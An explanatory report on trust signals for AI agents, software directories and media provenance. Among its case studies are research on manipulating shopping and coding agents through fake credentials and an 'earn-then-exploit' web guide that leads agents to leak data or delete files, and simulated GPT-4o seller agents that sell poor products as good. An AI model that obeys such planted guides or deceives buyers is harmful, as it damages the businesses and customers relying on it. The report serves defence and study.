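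Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful fake instructions. Dishonest businesses typically received fewer than one of three possible payments from these models. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. The two small models paid more to businesses that had invented credentials or popularity.

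Both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the contrast isn't only because some models are easier to influence than others. The shop's tag influenced Gemini more than either of the other models, but the restaurants' awards had little effect on it.

This makes sense given who controls each claim. Any restaurant, good or bad, can type "Michelin" into its own description, so the word doesn't help tell them apart. But a seller can't normally add a tag to the part of the page that the shop controls. An agent that discounts self-praise and gives weight to the shop's tags is roughly applying the signalling condition.

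But this scepticism helps only against credentials that a seller makes up. An agent that had learned to ignore boasts in a product description would have had no reason to ignore the badges Microsoft granted to fraudsters. Agents expect a badge to be strong evidence, even though one that was paid for or carelessly granted is weak evidence.

The marketplace results are also limited because all the businesses and customers were synthetic and each experiment had only five runs. The shopping agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. An agent that barely compares offers may pass over an invented award because it isn't weighing the descriptions, and this would look like good judgement in the data.

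There is other evidence that models don't reliably spot false claims. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested 19 models on 60 fictional cases in which a search returned a misleading document and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. GPT-4.1 included 90% of the documents and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93.3%. Even Claude Sonnet 4, the most careful model, included 61.7%. A false statement in an ordinary document may not look suspicious, unlike a string of awards in a restaurant's description, which looks like advertising.

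Schlichtkrull then added either a fact-check of the claim or a warning about the source. Both helped, and the warning helped more with all 19 models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell to 15.0% with the fact-check and 1.7% with the warning. So these models responded strongly to what an outside party told them about a source, more than to evidence against the claim itself. That is encouraging if the outside party is right, but an undeserved badge is also outside information about a source, and the ACES results suggest that agents respond to favourable information too.

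### Trust earned through genuine help

A website can also build credibility with an agent by being useful. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied websites that give an agent correct help several times and then ask for something harmful, a pattern they call earn-then-exploit. They tested three coding agents that can also run programs and operate business software: Codex running GPT-5.5, ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash, and QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus.

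The researchers built 56 simulated company environments, covering eight kinds of work and seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or permanently deleting files. In each one, an agent working on an ordinary task found a relevant guide on the web. The guide's first five pieces of advice worked, and the agent could confirm this. The guide then presented a harmful action as part of the procedure, although the agent could always finish the task without it. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the company's server recorded the harmful change, so the result didn't depend on what the agent said it had done.

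The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 cases with Codex (85.7%), 38 with ZCode (67.9%) and 34 with QwenCode (60.7%). When the guide contained nothing malicious, none of the agents took the harmful action.

The site's harmful request succeeded far more often when the site had helped the agent first. Without earlier help, the request succeeded in 25.0% of cases with Codex and 37.5% with ZCode. After five rounds of genuine help, those rates were 85.7% and 67.9%. Help also made two attacks from other research more effective. The success rate of one rose from 25.0% to 55.4% with ZCode and from 23.2% to 32.1% with Codex. This suggests that the help itself matters, not only the wording of the final request.

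Xu and colleagues call this "trust-like" behaviour and don't claim to know what happens inside the models. The agents may have come to treat the site as reliable, or they may have got used to following its steps and treated the harmful one as the next in the sequence. Either way, a site's record of good advice changed what the agents would do for it, even though the advice was no evidence that the site was entitled to request the final action.

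The fake sites also carried logos of invented organisations and words such as "official" and "certified". With these removed, the success rate fell from 85.7% to 29.0% for Codex and from 67.9% to 43.0% for ZCode. Codex was fairly resistant to official-looking branding alone (25.0%) and to earlier help alone (29.0%), but not to the two together. The sites had awarded themselves these marks, much as the restaurants in Magentic Marketplace did. The agents may have found the marks more believable because the sites' advice had already proved correct.

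The sites also used four kinds of persuasive wording, and removing any one of them had about as much effect as removing the branding. For Codex, the drops from removing each element add up to far more than 86 points, so the elements must have depended on one another. This means that 57 of Codex's 86 percentage points can't be attributed to the branding alone.

Newer models weren't always safer. The attack succeeded against ZCode in 25.0% of cases when it ran the older GLM-5.1 and 67.9% when it ran GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers think the newer model gave more priority to finishing the task, while the older one did more checks of its own. Under attack and with no defence, ZCode and Codex still completed more than 90% of their assigned tasks, so a company that checked only whether the work was finished would usually have missed the harm.

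To test whether agents would find such a guide in practice, the researchers put only the harmless help pages on the public web. ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 cases and used it in 43. It missed the right page in the other ten cases because similar pages ranked higher in the search results.

### What the defences left

Xu and colleagues then tried five defences on ZCode and Codex, each in the form of extra instructions to the agent.

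| Defence | Attack succeeded: ZCode | Attack succeeded: Codex | Task completed: ZCode | Task completed: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Treat web content as untrusted and keep sensitive actions within internal procedures | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Check names and identifiers against a trusted registry | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| Label data by source and require trusted data for sensitive actions | 14.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
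| Use web pages for facts, but not as the reason for a sensitive action | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Check the source, necessity and authorisation of each sensitive action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The registry check comes closest to verifying a badge. It stopped most of the attacks and hardly affected the agents' ordinary work, but it still let through 7 of the 56 attacks on ZCode and 10 of those on Codex. A registered identifier gives the agent evidence of identity but, as Xu and colleagues explain, it doesn't show that anyone has authorised the operation connected with it.

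The table is a weak basis for ranking the defences. Each of the 56 cases accounts for 1.8 percentage points, so some of the gaps between defences amount to two or three cases. The researchers gave each attack up to two attempts and counted it as successful if either worked, which makes the success rates higher than they would be for a single attempt. They also adapted the existing defences into prompts, although some were originally changes to a model's training or to the software around it. The full versions of those defences might perform better.

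The last defence, which checks each action, is the researchers' own, and the test suited it unusually well. One of its rules is to refuse a sensitive action whenever the task can be finished safely without it. All 56 environments were designed to have a safe way to finish the task, so an agent that followed the rule could refuse the harmful action and still complete its work. A harder test would include legitimate tasks that require a sensitive action, which an agent that refused too readily would fail.

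## What happens when a badged tool changes after review?

A reviewer examines one version of a tool, but the badge is usually attached to the tool's listing and stays there when the developer releases the next version. Suppose the travel company's agent installed version 2.0 of its "verified" email tool, which a reviewer had tested. A month later, version 2.1 comes out and the company's computers install it overnight. The listing still has its checkmark and the agent has no reason to reconsider the tool, so code that no reviewer has examined now handles the company's mail.

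A dishonest developer can exploit a badge without deceiving the reviewer, by submitting a version that works as claimed and changing it after review. A developer may also earn a badge with no plan to misuse it, but later run short of money or sell the tool to a less scrupulous owner.

### Urban VPN

Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension advertised as a way to protect privacy. By late 2025 its Chrome version had about six million users, a 4.7-star rating and Google's "Featured" badge. Google says its staff review every extension before awarding the badge, and that Featured extensions "meet a high standard of user experience and design". In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that the extension was copying people's conversations with eight AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, and sending them to its developer's servers.

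Koi found that the copying began with version 5.5.0, which the developer, Urban Cyber Security, released on 9 July 2025. Chrome and Microsoft Edge update extensions automatically, so people who had installed a VPN months earlier received the new code. It ran whether or not the VPN was connected, and no setting turned it off. The extension also had an "AI protection" feature that warned users who were about to give a chatbot personal details, but switching off the warnings didn't stop the copying.

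The same code was in three of the publisher's other extensions. Together the four had just over eight million installations across the Chrome and Edge stores, and seven of their eight listings carried a Featured badge. Antipov (2026) points out in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* that the number of people affected is unknown. Some people may have installed more than one of the extensions, and others may never have used a chatbot.

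Urban Cyber Security did disclose some of this. Two weeks before the update, it changed its privacy policy to say that it would collect AI prompts and responses and disclose prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The policy also said that the company shared raw browsing data with an affiliate, BiScience, which Koi describes as a data broker. New users saw a consent screen that listed "ChatAI communication" among the data the extension processed, but Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) explains that existing users never saw that screen. The extension's page in Chrome's store, where most people decide whether to install something, didn't mention AI conversations among the data collected, and it carried the developer's declaration that it didn't sell data to third parties outside approved uses.

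Koi concluded that Google's reviewer had either missed the code or seen no problem with it. Google may also have awarded the badge before July 2025, after reviewing a version that didn't collect chats. Koi gives no date for the review. Users couldn't have told from the badge whether Google had reviewed the version they were using, because the badge looks the same either way.

The badge stayed for more than five months after the update. Google withdrew it shortly after the report came out, and a day later all four extensions were gone from Chrome's store, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). It isn't clear whether Google or the developer removed them. Microsoft removed its own badge but left the extensions available for a few more days.

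Antipov reports that Urban Cyber Security has denied collecting chats covertly. A Californian has since brought a proposed class action against the company, and a federal court registered the case on 3 December 2026. The privacy policy will probably matter a good deal in it. Gizmodo found in a 2026 review that Urban VPN still lists chatbot prompts and replies among the data it shares, now in aggregated form.

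### postmark-mcp

Unlike Urban VPN, postmark-mcp, an email tool for AI agents, had no formal badge. Companies use the Postmark service to send email, and its owner, ActiveCampaign, publishes a genuine MCP server for it on GitHub. The developer of postmark-mcp copied that server's code and published it under the same name on npm, which also distributes TanStack's packages.

The first fifteen releases worked as they should, and developers recommended the tool to one another. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address. Koi, which also exposed this case, says the developer used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects. He didn't reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. That stopped new downloads, but SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* notes that copies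 already installed went on leaking mail.

The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, and the other figures are guesses. Koi assumed that 20% of the downloads were in active use, which gave it 300 organisations, and that each one sent 10 to 50 emails a day. It therefore estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer. Koi calls this a rough guess, and it could be much too high or much too low. A single company can download a package many times, since automated systems often fetch a fresh copy whenever they rebuild a program, but 1,500 is only one week's downloads and the tool had been available for longer. Koi also sells software that detects this kind of change, so it has a reason to make the danger sound large.

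People trusted postmark-mcp because it had a familiar name and a clean record. A publisher's signature wouldn't have helped them, because the same person released the good versions and the bad one. The name was misleading from the start, which a company could have noticed by comparing the publisher's account with ActiveCampaign's. The record was accurate, but it covered only the versions before 1.0.16. Websites can gain an agent's trust in much the same way, by providing good advice before a harmful request.

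### When a good record is worth spending

A developer who cheats loses the future income from a good reputation. Suppose an email tool earns its developer $100 a month, and selling its users' messages would bring in $2,000 before anyone noticed. A developer who expects to run the tool for three more years would give up $3,600, so cheating would lose money. One who plans to quit in a year would give up only $1,200, so cheating would be profitable. If the tool is free, as Urban VPN and postmark-mcp were, the developer may have little income to lose.

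Reputation therefore deters sellers less when they are about to leave the market. Cabral and Hortaçsu found signs of this among eBay sellers, whose negative feedback rose by 44% before they left. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who cite that result in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for the same effect among AI agents. They simulated a market in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and they repeated the experiment five times.

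Sellers could make good products for $4 or poor ones for $2. Products advertised as good sold for a fixed $8, and those advertised as poor sold for a fixed $3. An honest seller earned $4 on a good product or $1 on a poor one, while a seller who passed off a poor product as good earned $6. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then leave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

The researchers also asked each seller whether it would switch to poor products to maximise its profit if the market were about to close and its reputation were about to be deleted. Every seller said yes in every round. But the question was hypothetical, offered only two options, and was put to agents instructed to maximise profit. The wording may also have mattered. When a different question asked sellers whether they would "act dishonestly" while feedback was delayed, they chose to do so only 16.2% of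 the time.

The sellers' behavior is less clear-cut. On average, about 46 of the 357 sales in a run (13%) were poor products sold as good. Sellers wrote more about deception in rounds 8 to 10, but the number of poor products stayed at 10 to 13 a round from the second round onwards, with no obvious jump at the end. Buyers also had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so a bad rating never lost anyone a sale. A seller interested only in profit would therefore have cheated from the first round. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might plan further ahead or cheat less.

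Lei and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a seller could stake $8 on a claim of good quality, and a buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 earned by selling honestly once *p* is above one quarter. In the runs with stakes, false sales fell to about 14 out of 462, or 3%. But when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, the number of false sales was about the same with stakes as without.

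A directory could likewise require developers to put down a deposit, which they would forfeit if a later version turned harmful. This would raise *L*, the loss from being caught cheating, in the signalling condition. But buyers in the simulation always found out what they had bought, whereas postmark-mcp's users had no sign that anyone was copying their mail. Somebody would therefore still have to inspect the new version for the deposit to work.

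### Scanning every skill on ClawHub

A directory can inspect far more versions if software checks them. ClawHub, a public market for skills that extend the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, has had good reason to check its skills. In 2026, the company that exposed Urban VPN and postmark-mcp audited 2,857 of them and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It later raised its count to 824 as the market grew. Some of the malicious skills stole passwords, and others gave an outsider control of the user's computer.

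Before listing a skill, ClawHub runs three scanners on it. VirusTotal submits the files to about seventy antivirus programs and similar services. A static analyser searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as commands that delete files. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses a language model to help judge whether a skill's instructions request too much access or do things its description leaves out. ClawScan then combines the results with information about the skill's origin and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Signing approved skills was still a proposal at the end of May 2026.

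*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills. The researchers work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own systems, but the results aren't flattering to any single scanner.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analyser | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
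|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 by all three. This is partly because SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills while the other two flagged 7 or 8% each, so most of SkillSpector's flags could not have been matched by another scanner. SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser did. Comparing VirusTotal with the static analyser is more informative, because both look at the files themselves and they flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434). Their flags overlapped on only 586 skills, when chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 340.

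Koc and colleagues think the scanners disagree because they look for different things. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, while SkillSpector mostly flags skills with a lot of power, many of which are legitimate. One skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files got both SkillSpector's highest risk score and a clean verdict. Both results seem right, because the skill does what its description says but needs access to private notes. Skills from known authors still need these checks. ClawScan marked a Roku television remote control as suspicious, although an established OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it could also take commands through channels that its description didn't properly explain.

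The verdicts in the table came from a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, that was given the scanners' results, so they aren't established facts about each skill. The figures are better evidence of how much the scanners differ than of how many skills are dangerous.

### What "scan passed" can mean

A "scan passed" label can support a narrow claim: on a certain date, certain scanners found none of the patterns they check for in a certain set of files. The choice of scanner matters a great deal. SkillSpector left 93% of the malicious skills unflagged, compared with 51% of the other skills. A relying party that saw only "SkillSpector: no issues" would have had no reason to think a skill was less likely to be malicious, and arguably a slight reason to think it was more likely. This isn't quite a fair test of SkillSpector, because NVIDIA didn't build it to find malware. The study also counts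 a missing or failed scan as no flag, so SkillSpector may never have produced a result for some of the malicious skills.

A skill can pass all three scanners and still be malicious. All three missed 50 of the 206 malicious skills, which ClawScan identified from other information, such as where they came from. Security researchers have also shown that people who write malicious software can often disguise it from automated scanners. VirusTotal had no result for 1,580 skills and an out-of-date one for another 233. A directory shouldn't show these skills as having passed.

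None of the three scanners fully monitors what a skill does in use. According to Koc and colleagues, the most accurate test is to run the skill in a sealed-off environment and watch which tools it calls and where it sends data, but they consider this too expensive to do easily for a whole market. Such a test would have a good chance of catching a tool like postmark-mcp, which sent a hidden copy of every email, but it could miss one that does nothing harmful during its first month.

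### Tying approval to a version

The most direct way to handle changes after approval is to attach the badge to a file instead of a listing. Software can compute a hash, a short string that in practice changes whenever the file's contents do. The directory records the hash of the version it reviewed, and the agent's software compares that with the hash of the version about to run. If the two differ, the badge doesn't apply. Urban VPN would have lost its badge on 9 July, the day the new code came out, instead of in December. A company can also do this without a directory if it approves version 1.0.15 of an email tool itself and refuses every later version until somebody has reviewed it.

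Reviewing every update takes a lot of work. A directory of 10,000 tools, each updated twice a month, would need about 125 full-time reviewers if each review took an hour. With fewer reviewers, updates would have to wait. When an update fixed a known security flaw, users would have to choose between the approved version with the flaw and the repaired version without a badge. Developers who fix problems quickly would have their tools unbadged for the most time. Users who often saw good tools lose their badges might also stop caring whether a tool had one.

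Hashes also don't work for a tool that runs on its developer's computers, as many MCP servers do. The agent sends requests to the tool but never receives the program, so it has no code to hash. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found developers changing the code on their side after approval. For hosted tools, a directory can only repeat its tests from time to time, preferably without warning and from accounts that look like ordinary customers.

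Reviewing a tool again only when it asks for new permissions saves effort on minor updates, but this rule would probably have missed both cases above. An email tool that can already send mail needs no new permission to add a hidden recipient. Koi describes Urban VPN's update as silent, which suggests that users didn't have to approve a new permission. Narrower permissions would make the rule more useful. If the travel company's mail system let the tool write only to customers with a booking, a copy to an outsider would fail, whichever version of the tool sent it. But somebody has to set up and maintain those limits, and they will sometimes block legitimate messages.

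Changes to a tool's privacy policy could also trigger a new review. Urban Cyber Security rewrote its policy to cover AI conversations two weeks before the update, so a directory that compared the old and new policies would have had time to ask why a VPN needed those conversations. This only works with developers who disclose what they're doing, which the developer of postmark-mcp wouldn't have done.

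Delaying updates gives other people time to find problems in them. A company might wait a week before installing any new version, which takes almost no effort and protects it from attacks discovered within days. A week would have made no difference with Urban VPN, because nobody reported the copying for five months. Delay also leaves the company exposed to flaws that the update repairs. The company could make an exception for urgent security fixes, but then an attacker would call a malicious update urgent, so someone other than the developer has to confirm that the fix is real. If every company waits, the delay protects them only if scanners or researchers examine the update in the meantime.

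Showing the reviewed version and date is the easiest change, since the directory already has the information. A listing could read "Reviewed: version 5.4, March 2025. Current version: 5.5, not reviewed." (These details are invented.) Koc and colleagues recommend that future releases of their data record the version of the skill scanned, the version of each scanner, and when the scan ran. A scan run before the scanner could detect a new kind of attack is weaker evidence than a later one, even if the skill hasn't changed.

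Many people won't read the extra line, and AI coding assistants rarely checked trust signals when they had the chance. But an agent's software can make the comparison automatically if the directory publishes the version and hash in a machine-readable form. The travel company could then have its software stay on the reviewed version by default and require a person's approval before installing any update that changes where the tool sends data. Routine updates could go through after an automated comparison with the previous version. That comparison would miss some harmful changes, but the company could realistically keep this process going.

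## What does a provenance label prove, and how has it failed?

A badge tied to one exact version of a tool can't cover later versions that nobody has reviewed. Provenance labels for pictures, video and sound are already tied to a single file in this way, and they stop matching if the file changes. The best-known kind is the content credential. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) defines its format. C2PA began in 2021, when an Adobe-led project joined with one led by Microsoft and the BBC.

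### From the camera to the screen

Suppose a hotel sends the travel company a photo of its new swimming pool, taken with a camera that writes content credentials. The company wants some assurance that the pool exists before putting the photo in a brochure.

When the photographer took the picture, the camera wrote a set of statements about it, called assertions. C2PA (2025), in a reply to its critics, explains that there are 20 standard kinds and that software makers can add their own. Two kinds are required. One lists what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other, called a hard binding, contains a hash of the file, which ties the credential to that exact photo.

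The camera then gathered the assertions into a single record called the claim and signed it with a private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up the credential, which is usually stored in the photo file.

The credential also includes a certificate in which a certificate authority names the signer, as it would for a website. C2PA keeps its own trust list instead of accepting every authority that web browsers accept, because the authorities on the list decide who can sign credentials that people will believe.

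Finally, the travel company opens the photo in a validator, a program or website that reads credentials. The validator recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. If all three checks pass, it displays the signer and the assertions.

Editing a photo can add more credentials to it. If the photographer brightens the photo in a program that supports C2PA, the program checks the original's credential, records the result, and writes a new credential that lists the original as an "ingredient". But the chain can have gaps, since many programs change a photo without updating its credential. According to C2PA, people can still trust such a photo based on who signed it last. That is reasonable if the last signer is a newspaper that investigated the photo, but much less so if it is an editing program, which cannot determine what happened during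 the gap.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid credential proves that a particular signer made particular statements about this exact file. C2PA says its system does not judge whether the statements are true. The US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts take the same view in *Content Credentials* (2025), comparing a credential to a food nutrition label, which helps people decide for themselves.

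The travel company therefore learns which model of camera signed the photo and what date it recorded, but not whether the pool belongs to the hotel. The photographer could have gone to a better hotel down the road, or photographed a computer screen showing an AI-generated pool. Even in the second case, every assertion could be accurate, because the camera did take a picture on that date. A false caption on a web page wouldn't affect the credential, because the caption isn't part of the file.

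Camera makers can narrow this gap a little. Sony says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a 3D check that can tell a real subject from a flat image on a screen. The check works only for still photos and would do nothing about the hotel down the road. Viewers are likely to miss these limits, since people in experiments have mistaken labels about a picture's origin for labels about its truth.

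### The Nikon Z6 III

Even the narrow claim is worth little if the signer's equipment records false information. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera write content credentials, a first for the company. The service was mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Photographers applied online, connected the camera to Nikon's cloud service and imported a certificate from an outside vendor.

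About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken. The fault was in a mode that merges several exposures into one photo, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* explains. The mode accepted a picture from a second camera that had no credentials, and the Z6 III signed the merged result. A public validator accepted the signed photo, even though nothing visible in it had come through the Z6 III's lens.

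Nikon's software signed pictures the camera had assembled as if the camera had photographed everything in them, so Horshack didn't have to break the cryptography. PetaPixel suggested that the camera could reject unsigned pictures when merging, or not sign merged photos. A third option is to use C2PA's "ingredients", which let a signer record that a picture contains another file and whether that file had a valid credential.

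Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, which it had described as a beta. Photographers could no longer get new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which would remove the certificate. A camera doesn't need the internet to take photos, so the suspension couldn't stop a forger who kept one offline. Horshack later got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

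Later that month Nikon emailed its users to say it was revoking every certificate it had distributed, which Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported. As a result, even honest photographers could no longer use the credentials on their genuine photos as proof of provenance.

Even so, some validators kept accepting the files. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the available tools could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but didn't by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures correctly failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source program for reading credentials, to turn the check on by default.

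Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, warns that a camera that hasn't reconnected will still display a revoked certificate as valid, but says that nobody will be able to view the provenance information. That may have been true of Nikon's own viewer. Nikon didn't control other viewers, so revoking the certificates worked only where a validator checked for it.

heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that Nikon had given no timetable for a fix. The service was still disabled almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). In October Nikon released another update for the camera. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) includes fixes for overexposed photos and for cameras that stopped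 responding, but nothing about content credentials. The service has therefore probably been off for more than a year.

### C2PA's conformance programme

C2PA generally responds to such failures by saying that it writes the specification and manufacturers are responsible for following it. It has set up a conformance programme to check whether they do. The programme covers products that write credentials, validators that read them, and certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that they meet its requirements. C2PA then publishes a list of products that pass. The programme also manages the trust list, which until recently was unofficial and maintained internally.

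A product that writes credentials also gets a security level, based on how well it protects the content, the assertions and the signing key. The certificate authority records this level in the certificate. A newspaper could therefore accept photos only from devices at a high level, instead of treating every valid signature alike.

A programme like this might have caught the Z6 III's fault. Its requirements cover the security of the content while the device is creating the credential, and a mode that signs other cameras' pictures shouldn't meet them. But an assessor would have had to think of testing that mode. Checking only how the camera stored its key would have missed the fault, because Horshack never needed the key. The security level also describes the product as it was when the authority issued the certificate. A later software update could introduce a new fault, just as an update can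 make a badged tool harmful.

The part of the programme that covers validators may be more useful here, because a validator that checks for revoked certificates by default protects its users from every faulty camera whose certificate has been revoked. If C2PA refused to list validators that didn't do this, photographers and newspapers could easily avoid the tools that accepted Horshack's pictures.

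C2PA calls the programme transparent and unbiased, but its steering committee has included Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, which have an interest in seeing their own products pass. The public list of who passed helps only slightly, because it doesn't show whether they deserved to. C2PA also says it has never asked for an independent review of its specifications, though it points to two that others have published. One is the NSA's paper, which supports the idea of content credentials but hardly counts as a test of their security, because it describes itself as introductory and leaves out the technical details of secure implementation.

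### Why a missing label proves little

Most pictures don't have a content credential. Photographers and software makers generally choose whether to use credentials, and many cameras can't add them. C2PA had more than 300 members by September 2025, but its members' products don't necessarily add them. A photographer may also leave information out for privacy. For these reasons, the NSA advises that a lack of provenance information "should not automatically make media less trustworthy".

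Labels also disappear. When a social media site shrinks a photo, it changes the file, and the credential is lost or no longer matches it. C2PA says this happens routinely on platforms that don't support its format. Anyone can also get rid of a credential on purpose by taking a screenshot, which is a new file without one.

A missing provenance label can be almost useless for judging whether a picture came from a camera or from AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 pictures are circulating, 700 from cameras and 300 from AI, and that 2% of the camera photos, or 14, still have a valid credential when people see them. Of the 986 pictures without one, 686 are camera photos. That is 69.6%, compared with 70% of all the pictures.

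The result changes if nearly everyone uses credentials. If 90% of the camera photos had one, only 70 (19%) of the 370 pictures without one would be camera photos. Suspicion of unlabelled pictures would then be justified on average, and the NSA expects that the public may come to share it. That suspicion would be hard on a witness who had removed the details from a genuine photo to stay anonymous.

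A missing "AI-generated" label is a little more informative, but still weak evidence. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, generators label 80% of those, and half of the labels survive being shared. Then 120 AI pictures still have a label and 180 don't. About 20% of the 880 pictures without a label would be AI-generated, compared with 30% of all the pictures. Someone who wants to deceive people will remove the label or use a generator that doesn't add one, so a missing label is even weaker evidence about the pictures that matter most.

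### Removing a watermark and forging one

C2PA's remedy for lost labels is the durable content credential. The signer keeps a copy of the credential in an online database and adds a watermark to the picture, made of changes too slight for people to see. If a website strips the credential, a validator can read an identifier from the watermark and use it to find the copy. The NSA mentions experiments that recovered credentials even from printed pictures. A signer can also use a fingerprint, which a program computes from the picture's features without changing the picture. Fingerprints can match pictures that are merely similar, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

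AI companies also use watermarks without a database, as a direct sign that their model produced something. Attackers can remove or forge either kind of watermark. Removing one leaves the picture unlabelled, which does harm, but a viewer who knows how little a missing label means won't draw a false conclusion from it.

Forgery is worse in this respect, because it creates false evidence. Suppose a newspaper publishes a genuine photo of a politician taking a bribe. The politician's supporters add an AI company's watermark to a copy and run it through the company's detector, which flags the photo as AI-generated. Someone could also put the watermark on an abusive picture to blame a company whose model never made it. With a durable credential, someone could copy the identifier from one picture into another, so that looking it up brings up the first picture's credential. The hash in that credential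 wouldn't match the second picture, but it also wouldn't match an honest copy of the first that a website had shrunk, so somebody would have to compare the two pictures by eye.

A signature is much harder to transfer in this way because it is valid for only one exact file. A watermark has to survive cropping, compression and other changes, so it can't depend on every detail of the file. Making a watermark harder to remove therefore doesn't necessarily make it harder to copy.

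A language model can watermark its text by letting a hidden pattern influence its choice of words. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that, for less than $50, an attacker could learn enough about such a watermark to forge or remove it. The attacks had an average success rate of over 80% against schemes that researchers had previously considered safe.

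In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues needed even less to forge some image watermarks. With only one watermarked picture and an unrelated image model, they could put the watermark on a real photo or a new AI-generated picture. Both studies attacked schemes from published research, so their results don't show how easily someone could forge any particular company's watermark. But a design that is safe only if attackers never obtain a watermarked picture won't protect a public image generator, which gives one to every user.

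### What the law requires

The European Union and California now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Article 50(4) separately requires those who use such systems to label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest.

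A voluntary code sets out how to comply. The European Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are good enough. In most cases the code calls for marking content with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, generally free of charge.

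Article 50(2) requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but it doesn't mention forgery. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) commits signatories to assess how well their marks resist copying, removal and modification. They must also measure whether their detectors can identify marks that someone has tampered with to misrepresent where content came from.

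However, the code sets no minimum success rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can test their marks against their own benchmarks, subject to review by the authorities. A company might therefore comply even if attackers could forge its watermark 80% of the time, as long as it had tested for forgery and could argue that nobody knew how to do better.

Two other parts of the code could make forgery easier. A free detector lets a forger test each attempt, though the code encourages companies to limit the number of requests. The code also says that a company may be unable to protect its signing key when its model runs on the user's own computer. A user who extracted the key could sign a genuine photo as AI-generated, and the signature would be technically valid.

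The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Since 2 August 2026, these companies have had to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. Where feasible, the disclosure must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Companies must also offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

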